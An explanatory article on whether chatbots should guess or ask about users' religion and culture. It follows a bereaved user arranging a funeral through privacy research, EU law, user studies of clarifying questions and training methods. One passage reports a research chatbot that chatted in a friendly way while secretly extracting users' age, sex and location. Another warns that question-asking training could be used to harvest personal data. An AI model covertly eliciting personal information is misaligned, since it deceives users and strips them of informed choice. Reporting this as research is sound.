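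But an answer creates an explicit record. If a hacker, an official or anyone else gets hold of the conversation, "I'm Muslim" is much stronger evidence of the user's religion than the name Farid. It is also easier to extract. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 80% of the demographic details in synthetic conversations and 75% of the details about mental health. Users tended to state the demographic details plainly, but often only hinted at the ones about mental health.

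Once in memory, records of a user's activities can reveal a sensitive fact more often than a plain statement of it. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of memory. When the assistant was told not to overshare, the second model's first guess at the fact was right in 14% of cases for the statements and 21% for the records. The records may have given the assistant more details to include in its replies. A system that avoids asking Farid about his religion but remembers his halal orders and prayer times may therefore protect him less than one that stores only his religion.

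A model can also ask questions under a pretext. Staab and colleagues built a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn each user's age, sex and home location. In 224 simulated conversations, it inferred these correctly 59% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. Farid has a real choice about answering only if he knows why the model is asking and what will happen to his answer.

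Users also give up less privacy when the model asks what they need than when it asks about their identity. If Farid says only that the burial has to take place within a day, his family could be either Muslim or Jewish.

### Inferred religion in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that offer services to people in the European Union, wherever the companies are based. Article 9 prohibits them from processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" or "religious or philosophical beliefs" unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, but it does not list nationality among these categories.

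The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly, in three rulings:

- *OT* (case C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. The court held that this was processing of sensitive data, because a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.
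- *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned data about the websites and apps people use. The court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
- *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) concerned online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. The court held that these are health data even if it is only probable that the customers ordered the medicines for themselves.

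After these rulings, a company would struggle to defend a stored label such as "probably Muslim" by saying it was only a guess or was wrong. It is less clear whether a first name alone counts as sensitive data. If everything that hinted at religion counted, almost every customer list would be sensitive, and none of the three rulings goes that far. A guess used for one reply falls between these two cases. The GDPR's definition of processing includes any use of personal data, however brief, but a model can change its wording without producing a label.

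Asking makes it easier to get consent, but consent has to be informed and specific to a purpose. If Farid states his religion to plan a funeral, the company can't assume it may use that information for shopping advice. He also has the right to see the data a company holds about him and to have mistakes corrected. The participants in Dash and colleagues' study used this right of access to get their ChatGPT histories.

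The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so Farid's father has no rights under it. A question about the father's tradition could still reveal something about Farid, and the reasoning in *OT* would then apply to him.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic, which would have excluded most inferences. The published proposal dropped this limit and would instead add an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the company's efforts to avoid them. The company would have to remove any such data it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them from influencing the system's output. The exception would not, therefore, allow a company to infer Farid's religion to tailor his answer.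 The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

### Voice and text in the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds a narrower ban. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

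The ban would cover a system that inferred Farid's religion from the sound of his voice, but not one that inferred it from his name or written dialect, because names and written dialect are not biometric data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices make the same distinction for a separate ban on some emotion recognition. They treat how a person types as biometric, but not what they write.

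The same guess could therefore be legal or illegal depending on how the system made it. If a voice assistant transcribed Farid's speech and then inferred his religion from the transcript, the ban would probably not apply, though the GDPR still would. The ban also doesn't list nationality or ethnic origin, so it might not apply to a system that inferred only Farid's nationality from his accent.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a general voice assistant, because the Act's definition covers systems whose purpose is to assign people to categories, and an assistant's purpose is to answer questions. Models' answers can change with written dialect. If the assistant's answers changed with Farid's accent in the same way, but it never labelled him, the ban might not apply even though the effect on him was the same.

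## What does it cost users to be asked about themselves?

If a model asks Farid instead of guessing, he can decide what to reveal, but he has to read and answer the question on a morning when he has little time. The question may also affect how carefully he checks the model's answer. A question about his religion or origins could make him feel like an outsider. Most of the studies below tested questions about shopping, travel, web searches or health, so they are a better guide to the drawbacks of asking questions in general than to the drawbacks of asking about identity.

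### More satisfied but less careful

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) studied what people do with a chatbot's answer after it has asked them questions. They recruited 180 native English speakers online and asked each to make three everyday decisions with a chatbot, such as buying earbuds or renting a flat in Chicago. The chatbot answered half of the participants straight away and asked the other half two questions first, each with a choice of two replies.

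Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the participant hadn't yet expressed. Someone buying a smart lock, for example, needed it installed within a week, but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. The chatbot asked about the preferences in two of the three parts, and its answer always followed the replies.

Each participant received three answers, two of which broke one of the fixed requirements. One answer, for people who wanted to fit the lock themselves, recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. They then either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed.

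| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating it afterwards | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Feeling that the chatbot understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Need to double-check its answers (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

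Several of these differences were only barely statistically significant, but they are consistent with each other. People were happier with a chatbot that asked them questions, and they checked its work less.

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct answers (by 15 percentage points) and faulty ones (by 13), but not noticeably worse at telling them apart. Whether this helps users depends on how often the model is wrong and how much a mistake matters. If a model gets one answer in ten wrong, its questions would lead people to accept 13 or 14 more correct answers and about one more faulty one out of every 100. That seems fine for earbuds, which the buyer can return, but one bad mistake in a funeral plan could easily outweigh the convenience.

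People accepted more faulty answers when the chatbot had asked them questions, and most of the increase came from answers with a mistake in a part it had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of these answers, compared with 43% when the mistake was in a part it hadn't asked about and 39% when it asked no questions. When participants wrote down what they wanted changed, they also named the mistake less often if the chatbot had asked about that part (23% versus 37%).

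Farid could run into the same problem. Suppose the model asks whether the burial has to take place within a day, and he says yes. It then gives him a plan for a burial the next morning but leaves out a document he needs first. The plan does what he asked, so he may not look closely at the timetable, where the mistake is.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for why people check less after answering questions, but their experiment couldn't separate them. Answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled. Or they may check less because the answer suits them better. People who got no questions received an option chosen at random, and they requested changes for reasons of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for people who had answered questions. If the better fit is the reason, a correct guess made without asking would also make people check less, so the cause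 would be tailoring rather than asking.

Users who had answered questions about themselves accepted more of the chatbot's answers, but they didn't rate it as significantly more trustworthy. A developer who surveyed users only about trust and satisfaction would see that they liked the questions but miss that they checked its answers less.

These results are for good questions on easy subjects. The researchers chose the best of three candidates for each question, and participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Only 17% thought answering them took extra effort. None of the questions was about identity, and the decision had no real consequences for participants.

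The mistakes were also the kind people can find fairly easily. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a statement that contradicted the chatbot's sources. If a model told Farid the wrong thing about registering the death, he would probably be even less likely to notice.

### How many questions people will put up with

People often welcome questions when they don't know which details matter. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), ten Americans discussed their own symptoms with two versions of a Google chatbot. One answered immediately, and the other asked questions for at least four turns first. Eight participants preferred the version that asked questions first. One said they no longer had to work out how much to tell the chatbot, and another compared it to talking to a doctor. Farid may have the same difficulty,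 because someone arranging a funeral for the first time may not know that the family's tradition affects the timetable.

People also have to notice the question. In the next round of interviews, the chatbot gave longer replies and put its questions in the middle or at the end, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One thought they were rhetorical. If a model put a question about burial below a long checklist, Farid's silence could mean either that he had declined to answer or that he hadn't seen it.

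Sayres and colleagues then had 130 people try two chatbots with their own health questions. One was an ordinary version of Gemini. The other asked specific questions in one column and displayed its best answer so far in another, so people didn't have to wait for one. When people compared the two directly, they found the one that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to them, but they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which one they would use next time. The two chatbots also had different layouts, so the questions may not explain all of the difference in ratings.

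Earlier systems asked many more questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), about 100 people looked for a product in an online shop by answering questions about it with yes, no or not sure. They answered between 11 and 21 questions per product on average, typically in four or five seconds each. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a similar average of 15. These figures probably overstate most users' patience, because Zou, Kanoulas and Liu paid their participants, who had just read a description of the product and could see the search results improve after each answer.

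Users' wrong replies nearly doubled the number of questions the system needed, from 11 to 21. One group of participants used a system that always received the correct answer, whatever they replied. Another group used a system that relied on their replies, 12% of which were wrong. In the second group, 34% said they stopped because they were tired of answering, compared with 14% in the first. The share who stopped because the questions were irrelevant was also higher, at 22% compared with 7%, and fewer found the system helpful, at 66% compared with 84%. A wrong reply can therefore lead to more questions that make less sense to the user.

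A bad question can be worse than no question. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people web searches to do, such as finding out about Bellevue, a city in Washington State, before a holiday. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A bad one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. People who got no questions rated their satisfaction at 3.33 out of 5 on average. The average was also 3.33 in sessions with only good questions, but 2.97 in sessions with only bad ones. When a good question followed a bad one, the average was only 3.04. These differences are small compared with how much individual ratings varied.

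An earlier experiment, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), found that good questions improved satisfaction, while mediocre and bad ones did harm. The two studies differ on how much a good question helps, but in both, people were better off with no question than with a bad one.

The question about the hospital was bad because it contained a wrong guess. A model could make the same mistake by asking Farid, "Which mosque did your father attend?" That question assumes a religion the model has inferred from his name. If his father was Catholic, Farid has to correct the model before he can get help.

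*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports data from outside the laboratory. On Microsoft's search engine, Bing, sessions in which people used clarifying questions had 16.6% less dissatisfaction than sessions overall. The comparison is rough because people chose whether to use the questions, and those who did may have had different kinds of searches.

*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of Bing's questions by their wording. Questions of the form "What would you like to know about…?" were rated good 94% of the time. "Who are you shopping for?", the closest on the list to a question about a person, was rated good only 57% of the time. Four good ratings out of seven would give that figure, so it may be based on very few ratings. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that people prefer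 questions when they can foresee the benefit of answering. This would favour questions about what the user needs. Farid can see why a model would ask whether the burial has to take place within a day, but he may wonder why it asks about his religion.

### "Where are you really from?"

Some questions can hurt people even when they take little time to answer. The American legal scholar Frank Wu has written that he likes being asked where he is from, but hates being asked where he is "really" from. The second question hurts because it rejects his answer to the first. Cheryan and Monin (2005), in *Where Are You Really From?*, quote him to introduce what they call identity denial, in which other members of a group fail to recognise someone as one of them.

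In one experiment, a White researcher approached people on the Stanford University campus and invited them to take part in a study, first asking some of them, "Do you speak English?" Everyone then listed as many American television programmes from the 1980s as they could remember. The researchers analysed the results for 46 Americans, 20 Asian American and 26 White.

Asian Americans spent an average of 3.1 minutes on the list if they had heard the question and 1.3 minutes if they hadn't. For White Americans, the averages were 2.1 and 2.9 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Cheryan and Monin conclude that the question threatened Asian Americans' sense of being recognised as American, so they worked harder to show that they knew American culture. White Americans who heard the question had no reason to think anyone doubted that they belonged.

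This was a small experiment, and it measured effort rather than hurt. But surveys in the same paper help explain the difference. Asian American students felt they belonged in America about as much as White students did, but thought other Americans saw them as belonging less. About a third of the Asian American students said strangers often mistook them for foreigners or for people whose first language wasn't English, compared with 7% of White students. The question therefore reminded many of them of a mistake people had made about them before.

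People also differ in how they take such questions. Albuja, Sanchez and Gaither (2019) point out in *Identity Questioning* that the motive is ambiguous. The asker may be curious or may want to exclude the person being asked, who has to decide which it is.

Users also don't know why a chatbot is asking. Farid might think that the model needs to know his religion to give good advice, that the company collects it, or that his name has made the model treat him as a foreigner. A question from a machine may hurt less than one from a neighbour, since nobody is watching and judging him. It could also hurt more, because he may suspect that the company designed its product to ask people like him. Cheryan and Monin's experiments can't settle this, because they studied encounters between people.

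If users did react to a chatbot as the students reacted to the researcher, the question could also produce a less useful answer. Farid might reply that he was born in Leeds and has always lived there. That would make clear that he belongs in Britain, but not when the burial has to take place. If the model then asked where his family was from originally, it would repeat the question Wu hates.

Asking people their religion doesn't in itself deny that they are British or American, and few of the chatbot users whom Gumusel and colleagues surveyed were hesitant to share it. Most people may be bothered less by the topic than by what the question implies about why the model is asking them.

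### How psychiatrists ask about culture

Psychiatrists have tested a way to ask people about their culture without presuming what it is. The Cultural Formulation Interview is a set of open questions for clinicians to ask patients during an assessment. Specialists designed it for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. An earlier guide had listed cultural topics to cover, but clinicians had to improvise the questions.

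The interview starts with the patient's problem rather than their ethnicity. *Culture hidden in plain sight*, an analysis of clinicians' experiences with it, lists its four subjects: what the patient thinks the problem is, what caused it and who can support them, how they have coped and sought help so far, and what help they want now. Patients can bring up religion or family in any answer if it matters to them, but they don't have to.

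Researchers tested a 14-question pilot version in 2011 and 2012 with 318 patients and 75 clinicians at 11 sites in Canada, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Peru and the United States. The clinicians had two hours of training and interviewed patients they hadn't treated before. After each interview, the patient and clinician both filled in a questionnaire and talked about the experience.

The questionnaires covered feasibility (whether the interview could work in ordinary practice), acceptability (whether people found it agreeable) and usefulness. On a scale from −2 to +2, patients rated all three at about 1.3 on average. Clinicians' average ratings were 0.75 for feasibility, 0.98 for acceptability and 0.93 for usefulness. The difference between patients and clinicians was statistically significant only for feasibility.

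The clinicians' doubts were mostly about practicality. Some found the interview jumbled or thought it came too early in the assessment. Clinicians made such criticisms after 107 of the 318 sessions, and patients did after 26. After 39 sessions, clinicians raised concerns about using the interview in routine care, such as the time it takes. The interview took an average of 23 minutes of a 54-minute assessment. Clinicians needed about 26 minutes the first time and 22 the second, and they rated the interview as more feasible as they gained experience.

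Patients mostly liked the interview. One said, "I felt like I was talking to someone I knew." A few became upset by what the questions brought up. But the patients' ratings don't show whether they found the questions too personal or the interview longer than they wanted, which are two of the most relevant drawbacks. The questionnaire included an item on each, but the replies didn't fit with patients' other replies, possibly because the negative wording had confused people, so the researchers removed both items from the scores. The remaining items on acceptability were whether patients felt at ease and whether they would encourage clinicians to use the interview.

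The trial also had no comparison group. Patients may have enjoyed having someone listen to them for 23 minutes, and might have given the same ratings to a long conversation that didn't mention culture. Clinics and patients took part voluntarily, so people who disliked the idea of such an interview were probably under-represented.

A later evaluation in Sweden had a similar problem, as only half of the patients approached responded. *Patients' and clinicians' experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Wallin, Dahlin and colleagues, 2020) reports that 114 patients rated the interview 8.3 out of 10 on average. The 15 clinicians again rated its feasibility lower than its usefulness.

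### What a chatbot could borrow from the interview

The trial at least shows that many people are willing to talk about culture with a professional who is trying to help them, but not that they would welcome a question like "What is your religion?" The designers added a question about cultural identity to the final version after the trial, so the ratings don't cover it.

A chatbot could copy the order of the interview by starting with the problem. It could ask Farid, "Is there anything your father or your family would want that has to happen in the next day or two?" The question is open, so he can mention a burial, a vigil or a priest, or say that there is nothing. He can also see why the chatbot is asking. But he has to know what his family would want, and the question may not remind him of a duty he has forgotten.

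The setting is harder to copy. The patients had come for an assessment and expected personal questions. A trained clinician could see if a question had upset them and could stop. The trial excluded people who were acutely suicidal, intoxicated or too unwell to take part, so we can learn little from it about someone in an emergency. Farid wrote two sentences and expects an answer. He isn't a patient and hasn't set aside an hour for questions.

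Even one or two questions could therefore feel more intrusive in a chat than 14 did in a clinic, because the user hasn't agreed to an interview and may not know who will see the replies. But some people might find it easier to tell a machine about their religion than to tell a doctor whose opinion matters to them. *Identity under threat*, a psychiatric study that used the interview as a research tool, notes that the interview hasn't been adapted for fully online interventions or evaluated in them. The interview's good ratings are a reason to try such questions in a chatbot, but the questions would still need to be tested there.

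### Who gets the questions

The designers of the Cultural Formulation Interview meant clinicians to use it with any patient, and about two-thirds of the patients in its trial lived in the country where they were born. A chatbot could easily question a much narrower group. If it asks about religion only when a cue makes it unsure of its default answer, it will ask a user named Farid but not one named James.

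In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a model what to do after a father's death. One hundred have names the model associates with Islam, and 70 of them are Muslim. The other 900 include 30 Muslims with names such as Adam and Sara, which are common in several religions. The model asks about religion only if the name suggests Islam.

The 70 Muslims in the first group get better advice but have to answer a question first. The other 30 people in that group, who may be Christians or atheists, are asked only because of their names. The 30 Muslims called Adam or Sara aren't asked, and the answer they get may not suit them. The remaining 870 people get an immediate answer, probably written with people like them in mind. The model may have asked only when it had a reason to, but almost all of the burden falls on people outside the majority.

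That burden also builds up. Farid may get a similar question when he asks about a wedding, a school lunch or a hospital stay, while James never does. Any one of these questions could be polite and useful, but together they would show Farid that the product doesn't treat him as an ordinary user. The model could save his first answer to avoid asking again, but then it would have a lasting record of his religion.

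Dialect could cause the same problem. Suppose a user writes in Nigerian Pidgin and the model asks whether they would like a reply in simpler English. The offer may be well meant, but it closely resembles the question in Cheryan and Monin's experiment. Someone who speaks fluent standard English and writes Pidgin to friends could reasonably resent it.

Never asking these users about themselves would also be unfair, because the model would keep giving default answers to people they don't suit. Black Americans worry more than White Americans about both generic and stereotyped answers.

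The model could instead put the same question to everyone who makes the same request. In the example, that would mean 900 more questions, which would take users 75 minutes in total to answer at five seconds each, roughly the typical time in the shopping study. Asking everyone would also help the Muslims called Adam and Sara, whom the model would otherwise have missed. A bereaved person may mind the interruption more than a shopper does, but nobody would get the question because of their name.

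Even when a model asks everyone the same question, it burdens some users more than others. Both groups in the Stanford experiment heard "Do you speak English?", but only the Asian Americans changed their behaviour. A question about religion is also riskier for someone whose community faces persecution than for someone in the majority. Farid sees only his own conversation, so he can't tell that James got the same question. The model could tell him, for example, "I ask everyone who is arranging a funeral, because some traditions require a burial within a day." Provided it is true, this explanation would remove some of the ambiguity that Albuja and colleagues describe.

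Questions about a user's needs are less likely to offend, but a model can still be unfair in whom it asks. If it asks only people with Muslim-sounding names whether the burial is urgent, they may not notice anything odd, because the question doesn't mention religion. A Jewish family whose name gave the model no clue would miss a question that could have helped them just as much. To detect this, a developer would have to send the same request under many names and compare both how often the model asked a question and what it answered.

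## Do models ask when they should, and can they be trained to?

A developer who checked whether a model questions some users more than others would probably find that it rarely questions anyone. Researchers have measured how often models ask questions when a request leaves out necessary information. The requests were about trivia, logic and everyday tasks rather than culture, but these studies are the best available guide to whether a model would ask Farid anything before answering.

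### How often models ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a standard collection of factual questions. The sample included 575 ambiguous questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one test, the models had to answer the questions, and in a separate test, they had to say whether each one was ambiguous.

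In the second test, nine of the ten models recognised 55% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When they had to answer, seven of the ten asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of those questions, and none asked on more than 4.9%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
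|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. However, the second column shows that the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the first half of that conclusion. Qwen2.5 14B could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. A model that has to look for ambiguity may find it almost anywhere. The low rates of asking are more reliable, although asking isn't the only good response to an ambiguous question, since a model could name all three actresses instead.

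Most models asked even less often when the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, and GPT-4o stopped asking altogether. So a chatbot that first finds a web page on arranging a funeral may be less likely to ask Farid what his family needs.

Those models are old, but newer ones do the same. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called VagueBench, which takes 250 complete, real requests to a commercial assistant and adds two vaguer versions of each. One original reads "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The first vaguer version keeps the details but hides the goal by asking the assistant to "work on" the article. The second also removes most of the details, leaving only "Help me work on this article".

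GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. Four open models did so for 1.2% to 3.6% of them. When only the goal was hidden, no model asked more than 8.8% of the time. Asking so rarely is easier to defend in that case, since someone who wants five bullet points on an article's economic implications almost certainly wants a summary.

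### How well models choose their questions

A model that is willing to ask may still ask for the wrong thing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for the right information, using 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Models could request one piece of information per turn before they answered. In most of the problems, the researchers knew exactly which facts were missing, so they could check separately what a model had found out and whether its answer was right.

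In the logic problems, models almost always noticed that something was missing, but they underestimated how much and often stopped asking too soon. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the facts it needed in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three.

Farid's message has at least two gaps of this kind, the place where his father died and his father's tradition. A model that asked only about the place could list all the right forms, and the burial could still happen too late for the father's tradition.

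A poor first question did little harm in the logic problems if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations in which the model uncovered all the facts was within five percentage points of the share when the first question was good. But a program supplied those facts, so the results don't show how people would react to a poor question. In search experiments, people were less satisfied after a bad question, even if a good one followed.

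In problems based on medical guidelines, models that asked questions in the wrong order were also less accurate, even when they eventually learned everything they needed. For a patient with pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. With Farid, a model should first ask how urgent the burial is, because that determines what can wait.

### Why training can discourage questions

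When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, raters typically compare replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues suggest in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that this could discourage questions in two ways. First, the benefit of a question is a better answer a turn later, which the rater never sees. Second, raters didn't write the messages, so they may not know what the user left out.

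Suppose a rater has to choose between a detailed plan for a funeral next week and the question "Does the burial have to take place within a day?" The plan looks more helpful, and for many families it would be. The rater can't see that the plan would be useless to Farid if his father was Muslim. If raters choose the plan thousands of times, the model learns to write plans instead of asking.

Herlihy and colleagues present this as a conjecture and did not study raters, but they did find that GPT-4 usually answered directly even when a request lacked critical information. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they added an instruction encouraging questions, the share of the vaguest requests to which Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B responded with a question rose from about 2% to about 47%. The model could evidently ask, but its training had discouraged it from doing so. Possible causes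 include raters' preferences and a shortage of clarifying questions in the example conversations that developers use for training.

However, the instruction didn't work well, because the model also began asking questions in response to 43% of the complete requests. It asked more often but was not much better at identifying when a question was needed.

### Rewarding questions for what they uncover

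Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5 27B to ask, using 4,680 other requests from the same assistant. Their method, DialogGRPO, works in five steps:

1. Break a complete request into separate facts, then hide some of them.
2. Have a stronger model, which can see the hidden facts, propose several questions. The model in training never sees these facts.
3. Put each question to a simulated user, who reveals a hidden fact only if the question asks for it. Repeat from the new point in the conversation until the assistant has enough information to answer.
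4. Score each question by the facts it uncovers immediately and by the quality of the answers it eventually leads to, with a penalty for each turn.
5. Train the model to produce these questions, giving the most weight to those that scored above the average for the same point in the conversation.

For a question that uncovers something, the score is:

score = average later result + bonus × number of new facts

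The later result is how well the final answer covers the complete request, from 0 to 1, minus the penalty for the turns it took. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bonus for uncovering a fact is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.05. "Does the burial have to take place within a day?" uncovers one fact and leads to an average later result of 0.70, so it scores 0.80. "Where did he die?" also uncovers one fact but leads to an average of 0.60, so it scores 0.70. "Were you close to him?" uncovers nothing, so it scores 0.60, which is the average later result at that point, 0.65, minus the penalty for a wasted turn. Training therefore favours the question about the burial.

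Counting later results matters because a question can be useful for what it makes possible. When the researchers removed later results from the score, the model uncovered almost as many facts per question, but its final answers covered less of what users wanted.

| Version of Qwen3.5 27B | Asked about the vaguest requests | Asked about complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% |
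| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Training led models to ask many more useful questions and only a few more needless ones. For the vaguest requests, a measure of how fully the final answers covered the complete request rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Most of the change in asking came from training models to imitate good conversations, so a developer could get much of the benefit without the more elaborate scoring.

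The improvement was much smaller outside VagueBench. On AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification 16% of the time, up from 1%. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with the same training asked 34% of the time. Both still answered most of these questions without asking, so the training seems to have partly taught them to recognize VagueBench's vague requests rather than ambiguous questions in general.

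A 91% rate might also be too high in practice. Zhang and colleagues estimate that more than half of real requests lack critical information. If a chatbot asked about nine in ten of those, it would respond to nearly half of all requests with a question. Herlihy and colleagues estimate that only about 23% of requests lacked critical information in another set of conversations, so the number of interruptions depends heavily on what a developer counts as critical.

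The simulated users wrote only in English and always cooperated. Real users may give half an answer, change the subject or refuse, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are probably an upper bound. They also warn that a company could use such training to collect personal information. Their scoring credits only facts from the original request, but it doesn't penalize intrusive questions. If the hidden fact is "Muslim funeral", then "What is your religion?" could score as high as a question about the rites the family wants.

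### Training with a limited number of questions

Another method rewards the model for the result of the whole conversation instead of scoring each question. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) applied it to requests for images, where they could compare the result with a known target.

They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs. One model split each description into details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?" The researchers hid between one and 15 details, and another model turned the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant, Alibaba's small Qwen3 8B, could ask a simulated user one question for each hidden detail. It then wrote a final description, and a judge checked how many of the hidden details it contained. The reward was:

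reward = hidden details in the final description ÷ all hidden details

The assistant had 32 conversations about each request. Training made its behaviour in conversations with above-average rewards more likely and its behaviour in the others less likely. If the average reward was 50%, a conversation that recovered 70% counted as 20 points above average. Details the assistant could guess without asking would tend to appear in every conversation, so they would give none an advantage.

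After training, the assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, up from 27.7%. When it wasn't allowed to ask questions, it recovered 13.6%, about the same as the untrained version's 14.8%, so the improvement came from its questions rather than better guesses.

The researchers then tested the trained and untrained assistants with 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and each round took 440 seconds with the trained assistant, compared with 534. The trained assistant's final images were also closer to the photographs, but the questions improved similarity only slightly with either assistant, by 0.016 with the trained one and 0.009 with the untrained one, on a scale with a maximum of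 1.

The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and participants' answers about 17 words longer. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that participants stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, but some may have tired of the long questions.

The trained assistant was worse at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask simulated users, it stopped too early, and the share of hidden details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when the number was fixed. In the study with people, it kept asking until the participant stopped, so the good results there don't show that it could identify when a question was worthwhile.

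The researchers also trained a version on simulated users who could lose patience at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, it did no better than the version trained on patient ones, recovering 66% of the details compared with 69%. This is the study's most discouraging result for Farid, who may answer only one question.

Farid's task is also harder to score. He may not know everything his family expects, whereas the participants could look at the photograph whenever they needed to. A judge can also check whether a car is red much more easily than whether a funeral plan met a family's obligations.

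### Noticing that practices vary

A model can ask about tradition only if it recognises that tradition matters. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) argues that this awareness is more important than a large store of facts about particular cultures. The paper takes the concept from the linguist Farzad Sharifian, who describes three abilities: noticing that practices vary, explaining one's own assumptions, and negotiating meaning when people may understand something differently.

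With Farid, a model would first have to notice that the time between death and burial varies. It could then explain that its plan assumes a week before the funeral. To negotiate, it could ask what "arrange" covers for his family, such as paperwork, washing the body or feeding visitors.

Saha and colleagues make their case with a thought experiment. An octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands and learns how two pairs of friends write to each other, well enough to impersonate the people on one island. Then a third pair arrives, with different experiences and habits. The octopus can't imitate a friendship it has never observed, and another new pair may arrive however many it studies. It needs to recognise that the newcomers are different, keep the conversation going and learn quickly.

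Cultures resemble the new arrivals because no list of them is ever final. Any combination of region, religion, age, occupation and interest can form a group with its own habits, and those habits change. Saha and colleagues give the example of dog lovers from Albuquerque. Almost everyone belongs to some small group that a model knows little about, so Saha and colleagues conclude that adding more facts will never be enough.

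No store of knowledge can be complete, but an incomplete one can still be very useful. A model that knows the funeral customs of the world's larger religions can help many families. Asking also depends on stored knowledge. A model that had never learned that some traditions bury their dead within a day would have no reason to ask Farid about timing. And if Farid doesn't know what his father's mosque or church expects, asking him won't help, but a well-informed model could tell him.

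The argument therefore supports asking questions alongside using cultural knowledge better than it supports asking them instead. Saha and colleagues allow for this, since they describe culture as a reasonable first estimate of a user's preferences when a system knows nothing else about them.

They also tried to measure whether a model notices variation. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left. A model that knows this should be unsure of the answer if the question names no country and much surer if it does. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

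H = −(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓) = 0.92 bits

The researchers put 25 questions about everyday customs to Llama 3.1 8B, with and without the name of one of five countries. They measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. Naming the country should have reduced this uncertainty, but it did so for only 48% of the questions for India and the United States, and 24% for Iran.

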